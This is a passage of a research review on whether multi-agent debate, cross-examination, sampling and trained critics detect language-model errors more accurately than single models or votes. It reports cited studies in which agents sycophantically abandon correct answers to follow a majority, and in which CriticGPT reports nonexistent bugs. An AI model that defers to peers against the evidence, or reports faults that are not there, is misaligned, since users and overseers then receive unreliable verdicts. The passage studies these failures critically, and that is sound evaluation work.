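On question answering and dialogue, the debate system caught more false items than FacTool but also rejected more true ones. Overall, it classified only five more items correctly than FacTool on question answering, two more on dialogue and three more on summaries. About half the test items were false. If only 5% of answers were false and the system's error rates on question answering stayed the same, about 85% of the answers it rejected would be true.

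*CSMAD* (Gupta, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a more recent detector from Amazon, sets up a disagreement between two agents without assigning either one a position. A model writes a second claim that contradicts the first. For "Chairs with cotton seats are durable", it might write "Chairs with cotton seats wear and tear fast". Each agent judges one claim. If one accepts and the other rejects, their verdicts are consistent and they don't debate. If both accept or both reject, they exchange reasons for up to two rounds, and a judge can settle any remaining conflict.

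If both agents accept, at least one must be wrong, because the two claims can't both be true. If both reject, they may both be right, since a phone's battery might have a capacity of neither 5,000 nor 4,500 mAh. A direct negation ("the capacity is not 5,000 mAh") avoids this problem, but using only negations scored lower on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions that Gupta and colleagues turned into claims. It scored 79.2, compared with 84.3 for the full system. The full system uses a freely worded contradiction unless a separate classifier finds that it doesn't contradict the claim, in which case the system uses a negation.

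These scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for true claims and the F1 for false ones, so a detector can't do well by rejecting everything:

| Method | BoolQ, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SciFact, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | BoolQ, Qwen3-8B | SciFact, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | 75.2 | 68.5 | 63.2 | 53.8 |
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 80.5 | 72.7 | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| Best earlier debate method with assigned positions | 82.3 | 75.6 | 70.4 | 60.5 |
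| CSMAD | 84.3 | 77.6 | 75.2 | 64.7 |

CSMAD scored highest in every column, by 2 points with Claude and about 4 with Qwen. It used roughly 2,200 tokens per claim, about 30% fewer than the other debate methods. But self-reflection used only about 525, so a fair test would also include a vote over about four separate judgements, using a similar number of tokens. Gupta and colleagues didn't run that test or publish margins of error. On Amazon's own product claims, 23% of which were false, they reported that CSMAD with Claude had 12.7 points higher recall and 3.9 points higher precision than self-reflection. They withheld the actual scores because of company policy, so outsiders can't work out how many true claims the system rejected.

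*Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with a vote and found mixed results. Seven copies of a model judged answers from TruthfulQA, either by voting once or by debating for up to ten rounds. Debate scored 1.4 to 2.3 points higher than the vote with three models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash (74.3% against 72.0%), and 3.9 points lower with Qwen2.5-7B. The stated error on each score was about three points, and debate used several times as many responses as the vote.

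### Detecting errors without dialogue

Two well-known detectors look for inconsistency without conversation. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, which Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales introduced in 2023, samples several more responses to the same prompt and checks each sentence of the original against them. If a biography says someone earned a doctorate in Maryland and most of the other responses name different universities, the sentence is probably a hallucination. The method also works on long answers.

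Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar proposed the same year, measures how widely a model's answers to one question vary in meaning. A second program groups answers that imply each other, so "Paris" and "It's the French capital, Paris" count as one. In its simplest form, with pₖ as the share of answers in group k,

semantic entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. The user chooses a threshold and distrusts answers that score above it. A lower threshold catches more errors but rejects more true answers, so the base-rate problem applies here too.

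One possible advantage of cross-examination over both methods is that it uses new questions. A model might answer "Hera" every time it receives the original prompt and "Hymenaeus" only when an examiner rephrases the question, so repeated sampling of the original prompt would never reveal the contradiction. If the model gives the same wrong answer to both wordings, as it did for the octahedron, all three methods can fail.

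Cohen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues, and Gupta and colleagues did not use SelfCheckGPT or semantic entropy as baselines, so their results can't show whether dialogue detects more errors than sampling does. (The "Self-Check" baseline in the Markov-chain paper is a different method, from the FacTool study.)

The two-answer check by Kalai and colleagues, described in the first section, allows a rough comparison. For Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, the check removed about 68% of wrong answers and 14% of right ones, with two calls beyond the original answer. On PopQA, the majority verdict of three cross-examinations removed 84% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones, with about 30 extra calls. These results seem to favor cross-examination, but the models are years apart, the questions differ, and the two-answer check did much worse with Claude Opus 4.5.

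## Why do agents sometimes agree on a wrong answer?

Sometimes all the agents make the same error before the debate starts, and comparing their answers can't expose it. In other cases, some agents start with the right answer but give it up during the debate. A better debate procedure might stop agents from abandoning right answers, but it can do little about errors they all share from the start.

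### Counting the flips

By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, given in the comparison with voting, an exchange raises accuracy only if a, the share of agents that are right beforehand, is below c/(c + h). Here c is the share of wrong answers that become right (corrective flips), and h is the share of right answers that become wrong (harmful flips).

If both rates stayed constant, accuracy would also settle at this limit after many rounds. Suppose each exchange corrects 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, which puts the limit at 85.7%. A group that started at 50% would reach 62.5%, 70.6% and 75.9% after three exchanges, then slowly approach the limit. A group that started at 90% would drop to 88.5% after one exchange and keep falling towards 85.7%. In real debates the rates change from round to round, but the limit still gives a rough idea of the accuracy that further rounds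 could achieve.

Some studies, including the one by Ferreira and colleagues, report flips as a share of all cases, so their figures need converting before they go into the formula. If 80% of agents are right, harmful flips in 4% of all cases are 5% of the right answers, while corrective flips in 4% of all cases are 20% of the wrong ones.

### What a panel of copies is worth

Agents that make the same mistakes provide less information than their number suggests. If every pair of agents has an error correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, then n agents carry about as much independent information as

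n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

agents. Three agents with r = 0.6 count as about 1.4, and ten count as about 1.6. However many agents join, the total never exceeds 1/r, or about 1.7. The formula describes how much an average over the agents would vary, so it is only a guide to how well a vote would do.

*The Cost of Consensus*, by Blaž Bertalanič and Carolina Fortuna, gives figures for estimating how far copies of a model share their errors. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent solved 25.6% of GSM-Hard problems, and at least one of ten agents was right on 39.7%. If the agents' errors had been independent, at least one would have been right on about 95% of the problems with ten agents, and on 45% with only two. By the same calculation, ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B produced at least one right answer as often as between two and three independent attempts would.

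Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, repeated its errors even more consistently. On a sample of 100 GSM-Hard problems, one agent solved 70%, and at least one of ten agents was right on 75%. Some of this overlap in errors occurs because some problems are too hard for the model, and agents that all fail on a problem may still give different wrong answers. But because their errors overlap, agreement among ten agents is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent sources would be.

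### Why repeated answers persuade

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) model mathematically what happens when agents read one another's replies. They assume a model first infers a "latent concept", the idea behind its prompt, and then writes a reply expressing it. One of their example questions is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*. The right answer is yes, and the concept behind it is the scene in which a character reads the letter aloud.

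In their account, the weight that a model gives to a concept after reading the other replies is proportional to

P(concept) × P(question | concept) × P(reply 1 | concept) × P(reply 2 | concept) × …

Every reply multiplies the weight again. Suppose a model working alone gives 80% of the weight to the real scene and 20% to the mistaken idea that a screenwriter invented the letter, and that the reply "No, Lincoln didn't write it" is twice as likely under the mistaken idea. The right answer then has 67% of the weight after one such reply, 50% after two, and 33% after three.

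The multiplication counts three copies of a reply as three separate pieces of evidence. If the agents' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the three replies should count as about 1.4 independent ones. The right answer would then have about 61% of the weight, so a model that allowed for shared errors would have kept its answer.

Estornell and Liu prove three results about this process:

- If all the agents are copies of one model, the probability that another round changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero as the number of agents grows.
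- If more and more replies point to the same concept, that concept alone comes to determine the next reply, and the question itself stops mattering.
- If more agents share a misconception, the expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls. A model has a misconception, by their definition, if a wrong concept seems to explain more than half of the relevant questions better than the right one does.

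The first result predicts that large groups of copies will stop changing their answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. The first two results describe what happens as the number of agents grows without limit, so they don't show how many agents are needed for these effects to appear.

All three depend on the assumption that the question and the other replies affect an agent's next reply only through the concept it infers. An agent that goes back to the question and checks a particular step doesn't fit this assumption. In the debates of Du and colleagues, for example, two agents that both started with wrong sums reached the right one. The account probably fits recall questions better than problems whose steps can be checked.

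Estornell and Liu showed a model 11 replies and varied how many gave a randomly chosen answer, while the rest gave a different one. The more replies gave the chosen answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. This held for GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. Because the answer was chosen at random, the models were responding to repetition whether or not the answer was true.

### Ten agents, three rounds and two controls

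Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the most detailed test of how these debates fail. Ten copies of one model answered each question, then revised their answers twice, and a vote decided the final answer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on GSM-Hard and on MMLU-Hard, a selection of MMLU questions in physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other pairing of model and dataset used 100 questions. They ran each experiment three times.

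Before each revision, a debating agent read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine. In the self-correction control, ten agents received the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answers. In the other control, they read reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt without providing any evidence about the answer. These are the results of the final vote:

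| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated text | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Debate scored lower than self-correction in all six rows and lower than unrelated text in five. On GSM-Hard, debate more than doubled Qwen's single-answer score, but so did both controls, so the gain came from revising and voting. Bertalanič and Fortuna note that the unrelated solutions may have contained useful arithmetic patterns, which could explain part of their advantage over debate.

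The GSM-Hard results for Qwen and Ministral are the best supported. The paper's p-values look too low for some of the smaller samples. For Llama on GSM-Hard, there were 20 cases out of 300 where only self-correction was right and 15 where only debate was right. That gives a p-value of about 0.5, but the paper reports 0.155.

The flip rates for the last round show where the debates were heading:

| Test and model | Harmful flips (h) | Corrective flips (c) | Limit, c/(c + h) | Agents right after the last round |
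|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56.1% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14.4% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 36.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 59.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 43.8% |

In five of the six rows, accuracy was already above the limit or no more than six percentage points below it, so more rounds would have added little unless the rates changed. Only Qwen on GSM-Hard had much room left to improve.

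The formula also shows that Qwen's agents were no more accurate after the exchange on MMLU-Hard, contrary to Bertalanič and Fortuna's conclusion that the exchange produced a net benefit and the vote then lost it. The agents corrected 18.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 12.9% of right ones, but about 60% of the agents were right before the last round. Corrective flips therefore raised accuracy by about 7.5 percentage points, while harmful flips lowered it by about 7.7.

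Other agents did not cause all the harmful flips. On GSM-Hard, 6.2% of Qwen's right answers became wrong under self-correction, where agents read only their own work, compared with 6.9% in debate.

### How much of the agreement was conformity?

The paper reports a "modal sycophancy" rate of up to 85.5% in its main experiments. It defines this as the probability that an agent abandons its own reasoning to adopt the most common answer among its peers. However, two table captions in the appendix define it as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, whether or not they changed their answer.

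The figures fit the broader definition. Agents that read about unrelated problems had a "sycophancy" rate of about 25% on four-option questions and 1% on GSM-Hard, roughly what chance would produce. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's rate was 85.5%, but an average of 87.2% of its agents already shared the most common answer before they read anything, so most of that rate was existing agreement.

A better measure of conformity is how much more the agents agreed after debate than after self-correction. For Qwen, agreement on GSM-Hard was 83.5% after debate and 73.0% after self-correction. On MMLU-Hard, it was 90.1% after debate and 81.7% after self-correction. The gaps were larger for Llama, at 21 percentage points on GSM-Hard and 16 on MMLU-Hard. The extra agreement made the answers look more reliable, but debate was no more accurate than self-correction in any of these cases.

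Right answers also disappeared during debate. After the last round on MMLU-Hard, at least one of ten Qwen agents had the right answer on 74.3% of questions with debate and 87.7% with self-correction. Chance inflates both figures, because ten agents guessing among four options will usually include a right guess. The paper's "oracle gap" subtracts the vote's accuracy from this percentage, so it is a poor sign of failure. The gap was larger for self-correction, even though self-correction had the better final score.

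Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard had a different cause. Debating agents abandoned 70% of their right answers in the last round, yet they agreed less than agents that corrected themselves alone. In 100 of 300 cases, self-correction succeeded where debate failed. In 56 of those 100, a majority of the debating agents had been right at the start, so following an initial wrong majority can't explain those failures. Unrelated text also hurt this model's performance, so reading long passages by others was probably part of the problem.

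In an earlier test on MMLU-Hard, a short reply limit made debate look even worse. With 350 tokens per reply, 82.2% of Ministral's final debate responses ended before giving an answer, and debate trailed self-correction by 26.3 percentage points. With 1,024 tokens, the gap was 3.3 points.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, behaved more as Estornell and Liu predict. On 100 GSM-Hard problems, 96.5% of its agents agreed after the last round, and no team changed its answer between the second and third rounds. Debate scored 58.6% and self-correction 63.0%.

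### Facing a wrong majority

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles to follow agents step by step. Each player in a puzzle is a knight, who always tells the truth, a knave, who always lies, or a spy, who may do either. The agents have to work out everyone's role from the players' statements. In one puzzle, Rachel says that she and Violet have the same role, Violet says Rachel is telling the truth, and two other players give more clues.

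The debating agents, usually three different models, first proposed a role for every player. They then discussed one player at a time and could revise their answer for that player after each discussion. If an agent began a discussion as part of a majority with the right answer, it was still right afterwards more than 97% of the time. If it began in a wrong majority, the outcome depended on the model:

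| Model | Right after starting in a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams | 3.6% |

Wu, Li and Li attribute the low figures to majority pressure. But these agents had reached the wrong answer themselves, so some may have been unable to find the right one. A control in which the same agents reconsidered alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

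Even so, the share of fully correct group solutions rose from 17.3% to 69.3% on puzzles with four players, and from 3.3% to 36.0% on those with eight. The gain may not all come from debate, because no control gave the agents the same time to consider each player separately without debating, and a stronger model could settle ties in the final vote. But the accuracy of individual agents also rose, from 35.3% to 77.1% with four players, so tie-breaking can't explain the whole gain. The result suggests that agents who tend to follow a majority can still benefit from debate overall.

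Two other studies from 2025 report harm from deference. According to Bertalanič and Fortuna, *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, by Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield, shows that debate can lower accuracy over time even when strong models outnumber weak ones, because agents switch from right answers to wrong ones. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, by Binwei Yao and co-workers, formally defines sycophancy between agents and reportedly finds that it makes groups agree too early and score lower than a single agent. One of its measures counts how often an agent gives up a correct position during a disagreement, which comes much closer to measuring conformity than counting matching answers does.

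False claims can also spread without changing any agent's final answer. In the clinical study by Jang and colleagues, Qwen contradicted the source far more often after reading Llama's drafts than after reading its own. Flip rates can't detect this because they record only the answers, not the reasons. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that a confident but faulty step may spread through a group working on physics problems, but they didn't trace such steps through the transcripts. Llama scored 39.6% on these problems with debate and 60.4% with self-correction, based on only about 16 questions.

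### Agents that keep their first answer

Agents rarely changed their answers on opinion questions. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three agents discuss 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Some groups used one model, some used three versions of GPT-5.6, and some combined GPT-5.6 Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. An agent's last choice was the same as its first in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, depending on the type of group.

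The tone of the instructions affected how often agents expressed agreement much more than which options they chose. Agents told to seek common ground reported strong agreement with the previous message in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% for agents told to stress-test each position. Yet in the two-agent debates, agents switched options in only 4% to 5% of turns, whichever models took part.

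Agents usually changed their choice when they reported strong agreement with a peer that had leaned towards disagreement. They did so in every such case in groups from one model or one model family, and in 55% of cases in mixed groups. Such concessions were rare, and each figure rests on 20 turns or fewer.

Agents may also have kept their answers because they agreed from the beginning. Terra and Inkling, for example, both started with "completely disagree" when asked whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl, so neither had a reason to change its answer. Qian tested resistance more directly by secretly instructing one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The other agent changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates. One opponent therefore rarely changed an agent's choice, but we can't infer from this how often nine would.

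The agents' reasons changed more than their choices did. In the debate about university education, Terra challenged Inkling's claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted the criticism and rewrote its explanation, but kept the same option. In separate measurements, Qwen3.8-27B rated its own earlier explanation about one point lower on a seven-point scale after a peer disagreed with it. Claims may therefore be passing between agents even when their final answers stay the same.

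### Does the type of question explain the difference?

Qian tested only opinion questions, and the studies also differ in their models and number of agents, so we can't tell whether the type of question explains these results. It might, because a mathematical argument can prove an agent wrong, while an opinion question has no correct answer to check against.

The choice of model may matter more. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their experiment with Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode, again using mathematics and exam questions, agents changed only 2.2% to 6.1% of their answers in each round, compared with 20% to 70% for the older models. Qian's agents also reasoned before they replied, and they switched about as rarely. Long reasoning may anchor a model to its answer, or it may make the agents' first answers so similar that they rarely disagree. After debate, about 98% of the Qwen3-8B agents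 agreed.

Reluctance to change can make debate safer. In Qwen3-8B's first exchange on MMLU-Hard, 0.6% of all answers flipped from right to wrong and 3.3% from wrong to right. If 85% of the first answers were right, matching a single agent's accuracy, h was about 0.7% and c about 22%, which puts the limit near 97%. Accuracy was 86% with a vote over the first answers, 87% with self-correction and 90% after debate. On GSM-Hard, debate scored slightly below both voting and self-correction. Each test had only 100 questions, so neither difference is reliable, but the flips suggest that a model can be hard to mislead and still open to correction.

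To settle this, researchers would need to give the same models both kinds of question, in groups of the same size, and use only cases where the agents initially disagree. They would also need to have agents reconsider alone, since some answers change simply because a model is asked again.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Hiding the agents' identities might stop them from deferring to a well-known model, but they can still see which answer is most common. In their experiments, Bertalanič and Fortuna labelled the other agents only "Agent 1", "Agent 2" and so on in the prompt, and warned that they "may be wrong". Agreement still rose without any gain in accuracy, so neither anonymity nor a simple warning is enough to prevent this. A direct test of anonymity would compare named and unnamed agents in groups of different models.

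Another idea is for agents to state how confident they are, so that others can give more weight to the surest answers. This fails if every agent claims to be certain. In *The Cost of Consensus*, between 78.5% and 95.6% of the confidence scores stated before debate were 100 out of 100, depending on the model, and the scores' correlation with correctness was at most 0.17. After debate on GSM-Hard, Ministral's agents reported an average confidence of 98.1, but only 14.4% of their answers were right. Wu, Li and Li found that letting agents see one another's confidence had no significant effect on accuracy. In Ji's panel, too, stated confidence barely tracked whether a verdict was right.

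Reducing the number of links between agents makes debate cheaper. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many of the other nine agents each Qwen2.5-7B agent could read:

| Other agents read | GSM-Hard accuracy | MMLU-Hard accuracy | Tokens per GSM-Hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-correction) | 61.0% | 66.7% | 5,396 |
| 2 | 59.7% | 60.7% | 8,251 |
| 4 | 56.7% | 59.7% | 11,134 |
| 9 | 58.8% | 60.7% | 18,240 |

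When each agent read two other agents' answers instead of nine, computing costs fell by more than half and accuracy barely changed. Agreement on MMLU-Hard fell from 90.1% to 81.6%. But no version of debate did better than having agents read no one else's answers. Raising the temperature to make the first answers more varied increased debate's accuracy by one percentage point or less on both tests.

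Choosing which replies to pass on looks more promising than passing on fewer at random. Estornell and Liu combined three changes: keeping replies that differed from one another, keeping those most relevant to the question, and having a model list and correct the misconceptions in each reply. In groups of six identical agents, the combination scored higher than ordinary debate in 13 of 16 comparisons, with two ties and one loss. With GPT-3.5, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 63% to 69%. However, the corrections take extra model calls, and the experiment had no voting control that used the same amount of computation. Some of the changes made debate worse when used alone.

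Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, trained a system called DEAR to make this choice. After each round, DEAR measures how similar the agents' conclusions and reasoning are. One small network selects which peers each agent reads, and another adjusts how much randomness the agent uses in its next reply. Training rewards the networks when the final answer is right and leaves the language models unchanged.

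These are average results for Qwen3-8B on four mathematics tests and four sets of other questions:

| Method | Mathematics | Tokens per problem | Other questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Self-consistency, 16 samples | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
| CortexDebate, which selects by confidence | 63.5% | 43,200 | 67.2% | 26,500 |
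| DEAR | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

DEAR beat self-consistency by six to seven percentage points while using fewer tokens, a much better result than debate usually achieves against sampling. It also did well on tests it hadn't trained on. After training on the easier GSM8K, it scored 73.5% on GSM-Hard, compared with 61.5% for ordinary debate.

The result needs an independent test because Wu, Song and colleagues evaluated their own method and gave no margins of error for these averages. One of the four mathematics tests has only 30 problems, so a single answer changes the average by almost a percentage point. It is also unclear how the networks pick the right answer more often than a vote does, since their only input is how similar the replies are. If every agent starts with the same misconception, the replies will be similar, and choosing among them won't correct it.

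## Do different models, outside evidence or trained critics make critique work better?

Changing how agents debate can't supply a fact that all of them lack. When Li and colleagues read 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer, they attributed 65 to agents reinforcing one another's false assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up during the debate but was missed at the final step. Critics might do better with something the first answer lacked, such as another model's knowledge, search results, training in finding errors, or a text that the debate's judge can't see.

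### Panels of different models

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) is the best-known early test of panels of different models. ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 each gave an answer, an explanation and a confidence score. Each model then read the others' answers and explanations, along with a few human explanations that had corrected another model's mistakes, and answered again. The discussion stopped when all three agreed or after three rounds, and a vote weighted by confidence decided the answer. Each question took three to nine model calls.

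One of their tests was StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated steps, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. These are the results on 100 questions:

| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 67.3% |
| Claude 2 alone | 73.7% |
| Three copies of ChatGPT, same procedure | 72.2% |
| Mixed panel, vote before discussion | 74.3% |
| Mixed panel, vote after two rounds | 79.0% |

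The mixed panel scored 6.8 points higher than the copies of ChatGPT, which Chen and colleagues attribute to diversity. But replacing Bard and Claude 2 with ChatGPT also removed the strongest member, so diversity may not explain the whole gain. They didn't test three Claude 2 agents with the same procedure, and the voting baseline also used ChatGPT. On GSM8K, one answer from Claude 2 with eight worked examples in its prompt scored 84.7%, close to the panel's 85.3%. The panel's clearest advantage was on questions about dates, where it scored 86.7% and Claude 2 scored 78.7%.

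A panel that included GPT-4 scored 87.7% on StrategyQA, compared with 83.7% for an ordinary debate among copies of GPT-4. This comparison is slightly better controlled, but with 100 questions, the 4-point gap is less than one standard error.

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether using different models works better than using only the strongest one. They used the layered design described in the first section, in which an aggregator reads several answers and writes its own. Keeping the aggregator and the number of calls the same, they gave it either one answer from each of six models or six answers from the strongest of the six. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often GPT-4 prefers a response to a reference response, the mix of six models scored 59.1% and the strongest model alone scored 65.7%.

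That test measures preference, and a preferred answer can still be false. The researchers therefore also used three tests with correct answers, and three models that were each best at one of the tests. In one of these tests, CRUX, the model predicts the input or output of a short program.

| Test | Best model, one answer | Best of 13 mixtures | Six answers from the best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, corrected version | 66.2% | 68.9% | 69.0% |
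| CRUX | 49.5% | 47.0% | 50.8% |
| MATH | 69.6% | 67.6% | 68.4% |

Combining answers from different models never beat combining repeated answers from the best one. On MATH, both methods did worse than a single answer from the mathematics model, probably because the model that combined the answers was a general one and weaker at mathematics. In more than 200 experiments, results improved with both the variety and the quality of the answers, but depended more on quality.

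The comparison assumes that the user knows which model is best for each question. When Li, Lin and colleagues combined the three tests into one, two mixtures scored 0.17 and 0.35 points higher than the repeated answers.

Debates showed the same pattern. In M3MAD-Bench, Li and colleagues formed panels from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and tested three debate procedures on text questions and on questions about images. The mixed panel beat the best single-model panel in only one of the six comparisons. With Du and colleagues' procedure on text questions, the mixed panel and the best single-model panel both scored 72.9%, while the worst single-model panel scored 63.6%. Mixing models therefore reduced the risk of relying on a bad one, which is useful on a new task, but rarely improved on using the best model alone in a panel. Ferreira and colleagues, whose mixed teams did worse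 than voting, also found that adding model families did not help once they accounted for the members' strength.

Choosing among answers may help even less with frontier models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 615 business questions. Claude, the best of the three, averaged 88.4%. Picking the best of the three answers to every question would have raised the average to 92.8%. Part of that gain comes from chance, since three answers from one model would also vary in quality. Discussion could in principle do better than 92.8% by combining parts of different answers, but all three models scored 70% or less on 43 of the questions.

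### Searching for evidence during a debate

If a debating panel that can search the web beats a model working from memory, the search may account for the whole improvement. A fair test compares the panel with a single agent that has the same tools.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) introduced MADAM-RAG, in which agents each read a different document and debate, and an aggregator then combines their conclusions. For example, if a user asks when Michael Jordan was born, one document might give 1963 for the basketball player, another 1956 for the computer scientist, and a third a false date. A good answer gives the first two dates, says whom each belongs to and leaves out the third. The paper reports that MADAM-RAG improved accuracy and worked best when the documents conflicted heavily, and that the result depended considerably on the aggregator.

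Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-MAD*, had two agents search while they debated whether a claim was true. One searched Wikipedia and the other searched the web. After each exchange, both could rewrite their queries in response to the other's answer and retrieve three more documents. If they hadn't settled the matter after three rounds, a judge model decided. These are the averages for GPT-4o-mini on four sets of 200 claims:

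| The two debating agents | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither can search | 51.8% |
| Both search the web | 62.9% |
| Both search Wikipedia | 63.3% |
| One searches Wikipedia, the other the web | 71.0% |

Search added about 11 points, and using two different sources added about eight more. The eight-point gain is more than three standard errors, so different sources probably help. No single agent had both tools, so we can't tell from the table whether the agents needed to debate.

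The paper's single-agent baseline could search only Wikipedia and scored 44.0%, 27 points below the debate. It is a poor baseline, because GPT-4o-mini scored 47.0% with no tools. Jeong and colleagues attribute the baseline's lower score to irrelevant or incomplete documents.

A competing debate system that collected its evidence once, before the debate, scored 68.0%, so most of the benefit didn't require searching again in each round. Rewriting the queries added 0 to 2.5 points, depending on the set of claims. But with Llama 3.3 70B, the competing system scored only 56.5%, compared with 74.0% for Tool-MAD.

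The medical results suggest a problem with the prompts or the grading. PubMedQA questions have three possible answers, so random guessing would score about 33%, but Tool-MAD scored 29.0% and the other two debate systems scored less than 23%.

### A single judge with the same search

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, did give a single judge more search. They compared it with a procedure they call a Tribunal, which works as follows:

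1. An advocate and a challenger each propose quotations that support or refute the claim.
2. A program checks that every quotation appears in the source.
3. An auditor decides what each quotation shows, without knowing which side the proposer thought it supported.
4. The program keeps the findings on which auditor and proposer agree, and derives a verdict from them. If none survive, it abstains.

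In an early test, every role ran on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, and could consult archived web pages about 100 real-world claims:

| Method | Correct verdicts | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 50 | 4,610 |
| Single judge, one further search and a second verdict | 50 | 9,533 |
| Tribunal with search | 47 | 94,642 |

The further search corrected none of the wrong verdicts, and the Tribunal used about ten times as many tokens and did slightly worse. On 100 new claims, the judge was right on 39 and the Tribunal on 36. Either gap could be due to chance. The model also did badly at this task, since answering "refuted" every time would have been right on 66 and 60 claims in the two sets. A stronger model might make better use of a search tool, with or without debate.

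Pavlíček and colleagues then gave every method the same evidence for 300 claims, to test how well each method read evidence when it didn't have to search for it. Human fact-checkers had collected the relevant passages, and the researchers mixed in passages about other claims. The possible verdicts were "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

| Method, using the 9B model | Correct verdicts | Tokens per claim |
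|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Vote over five readings | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| Single judge, overruled when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

When the Tribunal gave a verdict, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge's definite verdicts. But the Tribunal abstained on 132 claims, including 63 that the judge had got right. It also had almost no way to reach a verdict of "conflicting evidence", which was correct for 45 claims. When the Tribunal was used only to overrule the judge, it corrected more errors than it introduced and raised accuracy by three percentage points. Asking the same judge five times, with the passages in a different order each time, raised accuracy slightly more.

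This experiment also tested whether a critic from another developer catches more errors. With the 27B version of Qwen in the other roles, replacing the Qwen auditor with Google's Gemma 4 31B raised the number of correct verdicts from 156 to 164. The 95% confidence interval for the change was −1.3 to +6.7 percentage points. The share of definite verdicts that were correct fell from 79% to 77%, so the gain came mainly from the Tribunal reaching definite verdicts more often.

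Models from different developers may still be too similar to catch each other's errors. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier work on 71 models, which found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected by chance.

Finally, the researchers removed the relevant passages and left only those about other claims. The judges and Tribunals they tested still gave definite verdicts on 7% to 14% of claims. Some of these verdicts may have been right, because a model can remember the answer, but the passages provided didn't justify them. Checking the quotations made such verdicts traceable but didn't eliminate them.

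### Critics trained to find errors

OpenAI's CriticGPT (2024) was an early example of a model trained specifically to find faults in another model's work. People inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had just found it. Because the researchers knew where these bugs were, they could reward the critic for finding them. On code with naturally occurring errors, human raters preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time.

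CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. When asked for more thorough criticism, it reported more real bugs and more imaginary ones, much as a stricter cross-examiner rejects more true claims. People who worked with the critic found about as many bugs as it found alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones. In an automated debate, no person removes the imaginary faults before the model that wrote the answer reads them.

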